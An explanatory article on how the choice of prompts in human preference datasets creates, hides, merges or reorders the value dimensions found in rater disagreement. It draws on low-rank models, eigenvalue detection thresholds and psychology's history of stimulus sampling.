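# Choosing Prompts by Coverage to Discover the Dimensions on Which People's Values Differ

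## What does it mean to find value dimensions in disagreement without naming them first?

Companies that build chat assistants train them partly on human judgements. A rater reads a prompt (the message a user typed) and two or more candidate answers, then picks the answer they like best. Developers usually pool all the raters' choices, use them to fit a single reward model (a program that scores answers), and train the assistant to produce answers that score well. Pooling does little harm where people agree, but where they disagree, some people get answers they like less. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which 51% of the audience prefer one answer and 49% the other. A developer can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% unhappy every time, or give each answer in proportion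 to its support, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

The alternative is to keep each rater's choices separate and look for structure in the disagreements. If the same people repeatedly take the same side on questions that seem unrelated, a few underlying differences may account for most of the splits. A normative dimension (or axis) is a direction along which raters differ consistently, over many items, in what they think an AI should say or do. Researchers can estimate such directions from the choices alone and name them afterwards, but they can't find a difference that none of the prompts brings out. Choosing prompts by coverage means picking them so that the sample includes some from every part of the domain under study.

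### From one split to a label matrix

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) uses the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss." One answer offers comfort through the user's faith, while the other is secular and reminds the user that healing takes time. Suppose four raters split two against two. We can learn very little from that split alone, since a rater may have picked the first answer because she is religious, because it was shorter, or because she guessed that the user was religious. We need the same raters' judgements on other items to tell these reasons apart.

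An item is what a rater judges, meaning a prompt together with the answer or answers shown for it. A label is one rater's judgement of one item. The label matrix has a row for each rater and a column for each item. Here is an invented one, in which 1 stands for the first answer described and 0 for the second:

| Rater | Loss: faith or secular comfort | Wedding: family custom or own taste | Teenager refuses services: insist or let go | Gift necklace: long or short answer | Eclipse: long or short answer | Sum: right or wrong total |
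|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | (empty) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ana and Ben agree with each other about the loss and the wedding, and Chloe and Dev take the other side. On the two items about length, Ana and Chloe are on one side and Ben and Dev are on the other. All four agree about the sum. Two differences between raters are enough to explain every split in the table, and we can also use them to make a reasonable guess at what Ben would have said about the teenager.

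Real label matrices are almost entirely empty. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the pilot of what is now Community Notes, the system on X (then Twitter) in which users write corrective notes under posts and other users rate the notes as helpful or not. Each note is an item in the matrix. The pilot had 7,544 raters, 15,368 notes and about 160,700 ratings, which fill roughly one cell in 720.

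### The low-rank model

The standard model of such a table fits on one line:

label of rater i on item j = average of item j + (position of i × loading of j, summed over the dimensions) + noise

A rater's position is a number on each dimension. An item's loading is how strongly judgements of that item depend on the position. In the invented table, put Ana and Ben at +1 on a first dimension and Chloe and Dev at −1; on a second, put Ana and Chloe at +1 and the other two at −1. The loss item then has an average of 0.5, a loading of 0.5 on the first dimension and 0 on the second. For Ana this gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and for Dev 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The sum has an average of 1 and no loadings at all. The three filled cells for the teenager are just enough to solve for that item's average and its two loadings, which come out the same as for the loss, so the model predicts a 1 in Ben's empty cell. (Three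 equations in three unknowns always fit perfectly, so this proves nothing about Ben. Real studies need far more labels than unknowns.)

Statisticians call the model low-rank because a few numbers per row and per column approximate the whole table. Factor analysis, the older technique, uses a small set of unobserved variables to reproduce the correlations between columns. Matrix factorisation works on the filled cells directly. The computer starts from small random positions and loadings, predicts each known label, adjusts the numbers to reduce the error, and repeats. A penalty on large numbers keeps raters with few labels near the middle. Neither technique needs the wording of a prompt or the name of a value.

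Versions differ in detail. Wojcik and colleagues add a term for each rater's leniency, since someone who calls every note helpful would otherwise seem to hold a viewpoint. When raters choose between two answers, researchers usually convert the sum to a probability with an S-shaped curve. In *LoRe* (2025), a method for building personal reward models, the loadings come from the text. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the method learns a few directions in these embeddings that all users share, plus a set of weights for each user. A new item therefore has loadings before anyone labels it.

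The solution is never unique. In the invented table, we could rotate both axes by 45 degrees without changing any predicted label. The first axis would then separate Ana from Dev, with Ben and Chloe in the middle, and the second would separate Ben from Chloe. The labels determine the plane the raters lie in, but someone has to choose the axes by convention. For much the same reason, Freedman (2026) warns in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that the learned components are not interpretable in themselves.

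### A discovery from ratings alone

X's own model for Community Notes places each rater and each note on a single dimension. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted it with two dimensions, using 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million raters (about one rating for every 11,700 possible rater-note pairs). They then used a slightly later release of the data to test whether extra dimensions help predict ratings withheld from the fit. On a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 1 ("helpful"), the typical error was 0.377 with no dimensions, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three, so the second dimension improved prediction and the third barely did. They also shuffled the ratings at random and fitted two dimensions to the result. Prediction did not improve at all, yet the two meaningless dimensions still shared the variation equally, so the size of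 a dimension is poor evidence that it exists.

Andreou and Sirivianos named their dimensions after finding them, by sorting notes by topic and looking at where each topic fell. Notes on immigration, elections and climate were spread apart on the first axis, while those on scams were in the middle, and they interpreted this axis as left against right. Notes on COVID and Ukraine were furthest out on the second axis, which they interpreted as trust in institutions. As a check, they learned raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings on COVID and Ukraine. Including a second dimension still improved the predictions a good deal, but the one learned from those eight topics correlated only weakly (0.26, ignoring sign) with each of the two original axes. The evidence for a second lasting difference among raters is therefore a good deal stronger than the evidence that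 this difference is trust in institutions.

### Scoring people on axes fixed in advance

Most research on values names the dimensions first. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz lists ten value orientations that he holds people in all cultures recognise: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. They form a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses the World Values Survey to score respondents on these values. Several models tag each survey question with the Schwartz values it touches, and a majority vote decides the tags. Each response is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and counts towards the tagged values, so every respondent gets ten scores.

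Naming the dimensions first makes studies comparable. "Tradition" is supposed to mean the same thing in two studies that share no items, and *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports support for the theory from 82 countries. A designer can also use a theory to see what a questionnaire is missing. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) makes this argument against surveys that get a piecemeal picture by asking separate sets of questions on religion, politics and work. Dimensions named in advance can also account for disagreement. In *Labels have Human Values* (2026), grouping labels by Schwartz value removed nearly all the disagreement within items on two datasets, VP-Duty and VP-Rights, though splitting a handful of labels into any groups will lower measured disagreement somewhat.

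If researchers list the values first, a difference missing from the list cannot appear in the results. Somebody must also decide which value each item expresses, and people often disagree about that. When raters in *Whose Values?* (2025) judged which values social media posts expressed, the average rank correlation between two raters was 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Discovery doesn't require naming the dimensions beforehand or asking raters to explain themselves, which Barreto and colleagues point out they often can't. But the axes it finds depend on the items, two studies may not find comparable ones, and sometimes it finds none. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each rater's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. It applies this method to two large datasets of choices between AI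 answers, PRISM and Community Alignment (the latter collected by Zhang, Milli and colleagues). The personal part did not reliably improve prediction on either dataset; on Community Alignment, deleting it changed accuracy by −0.0007, with an uncertainty of 0.0019. The method does find strong differences when they exist. On synthetic raters with planted tastes, a rater's own direction beat another rater's by 40 percentage points. It could still have missed weaker differences, or ones the embeddings express poorly.

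Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the code released with *LoRe*. The code formatted rejected answers differently from chosen ones, so a model could pick the winner by its punctuation. Fixing the bug lowered accuracy from about 0.98 to about 0.59, so a model of raters can evidently score very well without having learned anything about them.

An axis discovered in one study can become a predefined axis in another. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived two axes from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival versus self-expression. Zhang, Milli and colleagues later treated those axes as given when they prepared answers for people to choose between. Their predefined axes therefore excluded any value differences that the survey's questions had missed.

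### Errors, tastes and values

Raters also disagree for reasons unrelated to values, including error. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys ways of modelling disagreement and describes an older family of models, dating back to 1979, that assumes each item has one hidden correct label and treats departures from it as unreliability. Newer models, like the low-rank model, give each rater their own position. Raters still make errors, though, and the survey cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. It is impossible to tell a slip from a conviction in a single cell, but many columns make it more or less possible, because convictions form a pattern across columns and random slips don't. Consistent carelessness also forms a pattern. Raters who never check facts will side with fluent wrong answers throughout, and an analysis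 will return that as a dimension.

Differences in the style of answers are the larger problem. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these disagreements by hand and sorted them by cause, allowing more than one cause each. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, formatting in 20% and 32%, and errors in an answer in 14% and 24%. Whether to refuse on safety grounds, which is much closer to a question of values, played a part in 16% and 0%. The necklace item in the table above comes from this study, and its two answers were 356 and 53 words long. The first dimension to emerge from data like these could easily be a preference for long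 answers.

The arithmetic does not distinguish a preference for long answers from a view about faith. Before calling a dimension normative, someone has to read the items with high loadings and judge what divides the answers, ideally after controlling for answer length. Some cases stay unclear even then. For example, one rater can prefer directness as a matter of style and another on principle. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, observes that a preference for answers that admit uncertainty may express humility as a value, while a preference for confident answers may reflect a different relationship to authority.

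### Where sampling comes in

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, who built a method for describing what such datasets contain, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three distributions:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(answers, given the prompt) × Pr(label, given the prompt and the answers)

The data come from three distributions: prompts, then answers to each prompt, then judgements of those answers. The first two determine which columns the label matrix has and whether a column can separate raters, and the third fills in the cells. As Movva and colleagues note, a dataset cannot measure a preference between secular and traditional answers if the two answers to each prompt are always both secular or both traditional. Likewise, if a model almost never writes the faith-based answer to the user struggling with a loss, raters rarely get the chance to choose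 it, and ten thousand more raters would not help. Recruiting raters is also a sampling problem, but it concerns the third distribution, whereas choosing items concerns the first two.

The sampling terms used here come from survey statistics. The prompt universe is all the prompts that a researcher wants to draw conclusions about, for example every message that adults in Brazil send to chat assistants in a year. Nobody has a list of all those messages, so researchers draw from a sampling frame, a list, log or generator that stands in for the universe, perhaps one company's record of conversations. A stratum is a part of the frame, such as a topic, a task type or a cluster of prompts with similar embeddings, from which the researcher draws a set number of prompts. A prompt's inclusion probability is its chance of entering the sample. If a researcher draws 200 prompts at random from a stratum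 of 10,000 health questions, each question has a 1 in 50 chance. A prompt that is in the universe but not in the frame has no chance, however carefully the researcher samples. Coverage is the degree to which the sample includes every part of the universe. A convenience sample consists of prompts that somebody used because they were at hand, with no known relation to the universe.

A study with N prompts and K labels per prompt has N × K labels in total, which equals M × R if M raters each judge R prompts. Zhang, Milli and colleagues showed each of 15,000 participants a random 20 of 60 prompts. This produced 300,000 labels, an average of 5,000 per prompt, and filled one-third of the rater-by-prompt matrix. With the same number of participants judging 20 prompts each, a study could instead cover 6,000 prompts at 50 labels per prompt. Giving each rater a random subset of the items and combining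 the results statistically is called matrix sampling. On Community Notes, people mostly rate notes they come across while using the site, so it doesn't use matrix sampling.

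## How can the choice of prompts create, hide or reorder a dimension?

In a hypothetical study, 100 raters all judge the same 100 prompts. On the faith dimension, some raters prefer answers that draw on religion and others prefer secular ones. On the authority dimension, some want an assistant to advise people to defer to whoever is in charge, and others want it to back people's own judgement. Among these raters, the two dimensions are independent. Prompts about grief bring out only the faith difference, and prompts about the office bring out only the authority difference. We can vary the number of grief prompts among the 100, keep the raters the same, and work out what an analysis of the labels would find.

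### Where a dimension's size comes from

In the low-rank model, a label is the item's average, plus position times loading, plus noise. To keep the arithmetic simple, let positions have a variance of 1 across raters and let the noise have a variance of 1 too. Every grief prompt has a loading of 0.3 on faith, and every office prompt has a loading of 0.3 on authority. Positions and noise are independent, so their variances add. In the column for a grief prompt, the noise contributes 1 and the faith dimension contributes 0.3² = 0.09. Adding up the columns gives:

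variance explained by a dimension = sum of its squared loadings over the sampled prompts

A dimension that m prompts bring out therefore has a size of 0.09m. With 90 grief prompts and 10 office prompts, faith has a size of 8.1 and authority 0.9, out of a total variance of 109. With 10 grief prompts and 90 office prompts, the sizes swap, even though people's values are the same. Ranking the dimensions by explained variance here reflects how many prompts of each kind were used, not whether people differ more over faith than over authority.

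Because the formula squares the loadings, one prompt with a loading of 0.6 adds as much as four with a loading of 0.3. A loading of 0.3 is weak, but not implausibly so. Two grief prompts with that loading correlate at 0.08, which is too small to notice in a single pair of columns.

A dimension therefore has a size only relative to a set of prompts. *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice* (McDonald, 2003) builds this dependence into its definition of a psychological attribute, which is that an unlimited domain of items defines the attribute uniquely. The faith dimension has a definite size once someone has specified the full set of prompts. A sample of those prompts can estimate that size only if it contains grief prompts in roughly the right proportion or the analyst reweights them.

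Saucier (1997), in *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors*, tested how the choice of adjectives affects which dimensions appear in people's descriptions of themselves. He had 700 adults describe themselves with 500 adjectives, then factor-analysed different subsets of the adjectives. Words for lasting dispositions gave five stable factors. A wider range of words gave two more, including one for attractiveness. When he extracted only three factors, the subset used made little difference, which suggests that the broadest dimensions are the least sensitive to word choice.

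### How small is too small to see?

Principal component analysis is the simplest way to look for dimensions in a full matrix. It finds the weighted combination of columns on which raters vary most, then the combination at right angles to it on which they vary most, and so on. The variance along each combination is its eigenvalue. With unlimited raters, the study with 90 grief prompts would have one eigenvalue of 9.1 (faith plus noise), one of 1.9 (authority plus noise) and 98 eigenvalues of 1 (noise alone), so both dimensions would be easy to see.

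With only 100 raters, the method can't distinguish the authority dimension from noise. Even if every label were pure noise, some combination of the 100 prompts would vary a lot across 100 raters by chance, and the method picks the combination that varies most. In large samples of pure noise, the largest eigenvalue is close to (1 + √(N/M))², where N is the number of prompts and M the number of raters. When N = M, this is 4, even though the true variance is 1 in every direction, so authority's true eigenvalue of 1.9 doesn't stand out.

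Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved how large a true eigenvalue has to be. Above 1 + √(N/M), it pulls one sample eigenvalue clear of the noise. Below that value, it leaves no eigenvalue standing out. In the example, a dimension is detectable only if:

0.09m > √(N/M)

With 100 prompts and 100 raters, the right-hand side is 1, so a dimension needs at least 12 prompts to appear. The authority dimension is therefore hidden in a mix of 90 grief prompts and 10 office prompts, but it appears if 20 of the 100 are office prompts. With 400 raters, the right-hand side falls to 0.5, and 6 office prompts are enough.

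The threshold takes its name from Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), who discovered it in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. They assumed complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as variables, and only conjectured that real-valued data would have the same critical value. They also said they had no intuitive explanation for the threshold. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) offers a rough one: the transition comes where the variance from the real dimension is about as large as the most variance that noise can produce in any direction. In a simulation from *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) with 500 variables and 1,000 samples, a real dimension of size 0.5, below the critical size of 0.71, left a histogram of eigenvalues that looked just like the one for noise.

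Baik and Silverstein's version covers real-valued data, any ratio of prompts to raters, and data that aren't Gaussian. It still assumes that raters are independent, that all but a few of the true eigenvalues are equal, and that N and M both grow large in a fixed ratio. It also assumes that the data are linear mixtures of independent, identically distributed ingredients without extremely heavy tails. Yes-or-no votes aren't generated in quite this way, so the threshold is only a guide for real labels. The predictions do seem to be accurate even when N and M are fairly small. In Baik and Silverstein's simulation with 100 variables, 200 samples and ingredients that were all −1 or 1, the predicted top eigenvalues were 4.67 and 3.75, and the observed ones were 4.71 and 3.62. Both true eigenvalues were far above the threshold, so the simulation doesn't test how accurate the predictions are near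 it.

Noisier raters and missing labels both raise the threshold. If the noise has variance σ², the condition becomes 0.09m > σ²√(N/M), following the general form in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026). When raters vastly outnumber prompts, the threshold shrinks towards zero. For Community Alignment, with 15,000 raters and 60 prompts, it would be about 0.06 if every cell were full and the noise variance were 1. A single prompt contributes more than that in the example, so a dataset of that shape is limited by which prompts it contains.

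### A detected dimension can still be mostly noise

Passing the threshold doesn't mean that the estimated loadings are any good. Johnstone and Yang (2018), in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*, give a formula for the squared overlap between the estimated axis and the true one, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are unrelated. For a dimension of size s it is:

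(1 − N/(M·s²)) / (1 + N/(M·s))

and it is zero at or below the threshold. Applied to the authority dimension, the formula gives these values:

| Grief / office prompts | Size of faith | Size of authority | Squared overlap for authority, 100 raters | Squared overlap for authority, 400 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 / 6 | 8.46 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 90 / 10 | 8.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 88 / 12 | 7.92 | 1.08 | 0.07 | 0.64 |
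| 80 / 20 | 7.20 | 1.80 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| 20 / 80 | 1.80 | 7.20 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

With 12 office prompts and 100 raters, the dimension is detectable in principle, but the estimated axis is 93% noise. Researchers name a dimension by reading the prompts with the highest loadings, and in this case most of those loadings would be high by chance. Even with 20 office prompts, more than half of the axis is noise. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) points out that the same formulas hold for perfectly Gaussian data, so messy data do not explain the noise.

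Collecting more data can hide a dimension. Suppose 400 raters judge 90 grief prompts and 10 office prompts. Authority has a size of 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, so the analysis detects it. If the same raters then judge another 300 grief prompts, the researcher has four times as many labels and authority still has a size of 0.9. But the threshold for 400 prompts and 400 raters is 1, so the analysis no longer detects authority.

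In this case the information is still in the matrix. If the researcher analyses the 10 office prompts separately, the threshold for 100 raters drops to √(10/100) = 0.32, well below 0.9 (though a limit theorem is a rough guide for ten columns). To do this she must suspect beforehand that office prompts belong together, which is one practical reason to record the stratum of every prompt. Other methods search for dimensions carried by a few unknown columns, and the threshold for ordinary principal component analysis doesn't apply to them. *Sparse PCA via Covariance Thresholding* (2013) cites a guarantee for one such method that requires at least k² log N samples when k of the N variables carry the dimension. For 10 prompts out of 100 that is about 460 raters, ignoring constants, so the guarantee doesn't cover a study with 100 raters.

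### Missing topics, repeated prompts and bundled values

If the sample contains no office prompts, the authority dimension has a size of zero. Omitting a topic can also lead researchers to misname a dimension they do find. Peabody and Goldberg (1989) describe an example from personality research in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*. In the 1940s, Raymond Cattell replaced all the ratings of intelligence in his list of traits with an intelligence test. Later studies left out the test, so they had no direct measure of intelligence, and researchers called the fifth factor "Culture". Peabody and Goldberg put the ratings back and concluded that "Intellect" was a better name.

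Near-duplicate prompts have the opposite effect and produce a dimension that is too narrow. Suppose the 100 prompts include five rewordings of one question about tipping in restaurants. Raters who favour generous tips in one version mostly do so in the others, so the five columns correlate at 0.6 with each other but not with any other column. If m columns of variance 1 all correlate at r, their largest eigenvalue is 1 + (m − 1)r, which here is 3.4. The tipping "dimension" therefore has a size of 2.4 and outranks an authority dimension that rests on 20 different office prompts. The disagreement about tipping is real, and a second group of raters would reproduce the result, but it looks like a dimension only because the set includes the same question five times. More raters make the problem worse by lowering the threshold. With 100 raters the threshold is 1, which two versions of a question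 can't cross because their size is r. With 400 it is 0.5, so two versions that correlate at 0.6 are enough.

Two real dimensions can also merge into one. This happens if every prompt comes from a mourner whose priest has given instructions for the funeral, and one answer recommends following the priest while the other recommends a secular ceremony of the mourner's own design. Every item then has a loading of 0.3 on both faith and authority, so each label depends only on the sum of the rater's two positions. The analysis finds a single large dimension, of size 18, with devout people who respect authority at one end and secular people who distrust it at the other. A devout person who distrusts authority and a secular person who respects it both land in the middle and look identical, because the direction that would separate them has a size of zero.

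To separate faith from authority, the sample must include items on which they conflict, such as a mourner whose secular employer forbids time off for a religious funeral. If k of the 100 items have a loading of 0.3 on faith and −0.3 on authority, the missing direction has a size of 0.18k, so six such items bring it above the threshold for 100 raters. Topic labels alone won't reveal this problem, because a sample could cover the office, grief and fifty other subjects and still combine the same two values in every pair of answers.

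### When one column holds different prompts

So far, each column has held one prompt. Suppose instead that every rater judges 100 prompts from their own conversations, half about grief and half about the office, in random order. An analyst puts everyone's first prompt in column 1, their second in column 2, and so on, as though all the raters had judged the same prompts. *Heterogeneous item populations across individuals* (Beauducel and Hilger, 2021) shows that when items are drawn blindly from q populations that measure q unrelated factors, factor analysis returns a single factor, whose loadings are the original ones multiplied by √(1/q).

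In the running example, the loadings shrink from 0.3 to 0.21. Over 100 columns, that still produces a dimension of size 4.5, far above the threshold. This dimension comes from the average of each rater's two positions, which shifts all of that rater's labels in the same direction. The difference between the two positions raises some labels in a column and lowers others, depending on which topic each rater happened to have there, so across columns it behaves like noise. The analysis therefore finds a blend of faith and authority and loses the contrast between them.

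The size of a loading rarely shows whether a factor is a mixture of unrelated factors. A loading of about 0.50 could come from one factor at 0.50, from two unrelated factors at about 0.70, or from three at about 0.80. Beauducel and Hilger show that only loadings above 0.71 (the square root of one half) rule out such a mixture, though they derive this rule for whole populations, without sampling error. They also describe a more extreme case, in which each person's items all measure one factor but different people get items for different factors. The correlations between columns are then exactly what a single shared factor would produce, even if every person has a factor of their own.

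Mixing leaves too few people with extreme scores on both principal components of a pair of columns, and Beauducel and Hilger propose checking for this shortage. In simulations with 1,000 people and two unrelated factors, the check detected the mixture 99% of the time when the original loadings were 0.90, but 28% when they were 0.70. When the factors correlated at 0.40, the rate never reached 80%. The check would not work with loadings of 0.3. It is much easier to avoid the problem by giving each prompt its own column and leaving a cell empty where a person didn't answer that prompt, as matrix sampling does.

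### What a balanced sample leaves open

Using 50 grief and 50 office prompts gives faith and authority each a size of 4.5, which makes both easy to detect. But principal component analysis chooses axes by how much raters vary along them, and here raters vary equally along faith, authority and every mixture of the two. Under Baik and Silverstein's theorem, equal true eigenvalues lead to the same sample value, here 6.7. Noise therefore determines which pair of axes the analysis returns, and another 100 raters from the same population would give a different pair.

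The two axes become hard to estimate separately even before the dimensions are exactly equal in size. In Johnstone and Yang's results, the tilt of one estimated axis towards another is inversely proportional to the gap between their eigenvalues. For 100 raters, the typical tilt of the faith axis towards authority is about 5 degrees at an 80/20 mix and about 18 degrees at 60/40. At 55/45 the formula gives more than 30 degrees, too large for the approximation to be reliable, and at 50/50 it is undefined because the gap is zero. The plane containing both dimensions doesn't have this instability. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) proves a related result for studies with few people and very many variables, where an estimated axis can converge to the space spanned by a group of true axes without converging to any one of them.

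An uneven mix does fix the axes, but their directions then depend on the researcher's choice of prompts. Suppose the office prompts load 0.21 on both faith and authority, while the grief prompts still load only on faith. With plenty of raters and a 90/10 mix of grief and office prompts, the first axis lies 3 degrees from faith. At 50/50 it lies 22.5 degrees away, and at 10/90 it lies 42 degrees away, close to an equal blend of faith and authority. Someone reading the high-loading prompts might call the axis "religiosity" in one study and "traditionalism" in another, even with the same raters. Good coverage can establish that people differ in two ways and which plane those differences span, but not that faith and authority are the right names for the axes.

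Researchers usually choose the axes with a rotation rule. A common one, varimax, turns the axes until each has some large loadings and many close to zero. Preacher and MacCallum, in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, warn that a poor choice of rotation, or of the number of factors, can drastically change what the results mean. In the original example varimax would work well, because grief and office prompts form two clusters with nothing in between. Psychologists have sometimes created such clusters on purpose. In 1963, Warren Norman chose 20 trait scales for use in later studies, taking the four purest markers of each of five known factors. As Peabody and Goldberg point out, he selected no scales from between the clusters, so researchers who reanalyse those 20 scales tend to find the factors where he put them.

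## What did psychology learn from choosing items for its own dimensions?

Psychologists have argued about problems like this since at least the 1940s. Experimenters disagreed about whether laboratory situations could represent the ones people meet elsewhere, and personality researchers disagreed about which adjectives to ask people to rate, because a different list could give a different number of dimensions.

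### Sampling people but not situations

The psychologist Egon Brunswik accused his colleagues of a double standard. They sampled people carefully so that they could draw conclusions about people in general. They also wanted those conclusions to hold in situations they hadn't tested, but they didn't try to sample situations. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004) review his argument and what later researchers made of it in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*.

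Brunswik's alternative was representative design. The experimenter samples stimuli, ideally at random, from the environment she wants to draw conclusions about, or makes stimuli that preserve that environment's properties. In a 1944 study, an experimenter accompanied a student on her daily routine at intervals over four weeks, stopped her at random moments and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. The study had one participant and 180 situations. Brunswik conceded that he hadn't precisely defined the population those situations came from, and anyone who samples prompts has the same difficulty.

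Brunswik also objected to factorial designs, in which the experimenter combines every level of one variable with every level of another. Such designs make variables that go together in life uncorrelated, and some of the combinations may not exist outside the laboratory. This objection conflicts with the advice to separate faith from authority by including items on which they clash. If only 3 in 100 real messages from mourners set the two against each other, a representative sample of 100 gives the contrast between them a size of 0.54, which is too small to detect with 100 raters. A researcher who writes more such items will find the contrast, but she can no longer say how much of the disagreement in real use it explains. Brunswik did accept compromises. For a 1937 study of how people judge faces, he and a colleague combined facial features systematically and then left out the unrealistic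 faces.

Even Brunswik's followers rarely used representative samples of stimuli, as he had asked. Dhami and colleagues coded 143 studies of how people weigh information when they make judgements, 74 of them by researchers who cited Brunswik or later work in his tradition. In 32 of the 74, participants judged real cases. Twelve of these 32 studies drew the cases at random, and another twelve didn't report how they had chosen them. The remaining 42 of the 74 used invented cases. Of those, 33 used a factorial design without removing unrealistic combinations, and only 3 preserved the combinations found in life. Dhami and colleagues also checked 43 methods textbooks. Almost all stressed representative samples of participants, but only 7 mentioned representative samples of stimuli.

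The evidence that representative design changes results is mixed. Of nine studies that compared people's judgements of representative and unrepresentative cases, six found differences and three did not. In one of the six, livestock experts seemed to use 9 to 11 features when they rated invented pigs on paper, but fewer than 3 when they rated photographs of real ones. However, each expert saw 64 invented pigs and only 8 photographs, and a regression on eight cases could hardly have detected many features. In another of the six, business students weighted the features of cars differently in the two kinds of case, but both sets of weights predicted their later ratings equally well.

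The results on overconfidence are much clearer. In a typical experiment, people say whether Atlanta or Baltimore has more inhabitants and how sure they are. When they say they are 100% sure, they are right only about 80% of the time. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting suspected that the choice of questions caused this gap. Someone who knows that Atlanta has one of the world's busiest airports will probably choose Atlanta, but Baltimore had more inhabitants at the time. Among the 50 largest US cities, choosing by airport gives the right answer 60% of the time, so a person who does this and claims 60% confidence is well calibrated on a random sample of pairs. If the experimenter picks many pairs like Atlanta and Baltimore, the same person looks overconfident.

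In their experiment, participants were 70.8% confident and 71.7% correct on questions about randomly drawn German cities, but 66.7% confident and 52.9% correct on a selected set of questions. The selected questions were harder, which might have explained the gap, but when Juslin, Winman and Olsson later reviewed 130 data sets and controlled for difficulty, overconfidence was still close to zero with representative questions. Hoffrage co-wrote both the original experiment and the 2004 review, but Juslin's group had predicted and found the effect independently. Winman found a similar effect for hindsight bias, people's tendency to believe after the fact that they would have known the answer. It appeared in 14 of 20 participants with selected questions and 3 of 20 with representative ones. In studies of visual perception, however, the choice of stimuli made little or no difference.

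Unrepresentative items don't always distort a result, but psychologists spent years explaining an apparent flaw in human reasoning that came largely from their choice of questions. Someone who finds a value dimension could make the same mistake by attributing to raters a pattern that came from the prompts.

### When one stimulus stands for a category

Wells and Windschitl (1999), in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, argue that a shortage of stimuli can change what a finding means, although researchers usually treat it only as a limit on how widely the finding applies. Suppose shoppers leave more room when they walk past a man than when they walk past a woman, but the experiment used only one man, Stan, and one woman, Mary. The result may be due to gender or to anything else that distinguishes Stan from Mary. Observing another thousand shoppers wouldn't show which,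 because the study would still compare only Stan and Mary.

Studies of child witnesses had this problem. Some found that jurors believed children less than adults, some found the opposite, and others found no difference. Most had used one child and one adult, who gave the same scripted testimony. Wells, Turtle and Luus instead used 14 eight-year-olds, 14 twelve-year-olds and 14 adults, and had seven participants rate each witness. Credibility varied far more within each age group than between groups. A randomly chosen eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a randomly chosen adult, so the earlier studies could easily have contradicted each other by chance.

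Even when the groups differ, a study with one stimulus from each can get the direction of the difference wrong. Wells and Windschitl call this diametrical error. For example, 14 children and 14 adults might be spaced evenly along a scale of credibility, with the adults higher overall but the top seven children level with the bottom seven adults. The child is more credible than the adult in 21 of the 196 possible pairs, or 10.7%. If ten of each overlap, the figure is 23%. Adding participants makes the wrong answer more likely to reach statistical significance. Using two stimuli per group is only a little better. When the groups don't differ, there is a one in three chance that both children will be more credible than both adults, or both less credible.

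Psychologists know this in principle but often fail to notice it. Wells and Windschitl e-mailed people in three university psychology departments a description of an invented study in which a man and a woman asked 1,020 strangers for directions. The man got directions 88% of the time and the woman 57%, and the researcher concluded that gender made the difference. Some recipients read about a "male accomplice" and a "female accomplice", while others read the same text with the names Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. Replies came from 106 undergraduates, 72 graduate students and 48 faculty members. Among those who read the category labels, no undergraduates, fewer than 10% of graduate students and fewer than 15% of faculty objected that the study needed more men and women. Among those who read the names, 8% of undergraduates, 46% of graduate students and 63% of faculty did.

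The same trick works on prompts. A researcher with a single prompt about religion might report that "religious questions" have a high loading on her first dimension. If she writes instead that "the question about comforting a bereaved user" has a high loading, it becomes obvious that she needs other religious questions. She would learn a lot about that prompt by collecting 5,000 labels on it, but very little about religious questions in general. Her comparison between raters is safer because they all judged the same item. Wells and Windschitl likewise exempt experiments that use the same stimulus in every condition. The confusion between a prompt and its topic arises when she compares topics or names a dimension after one.

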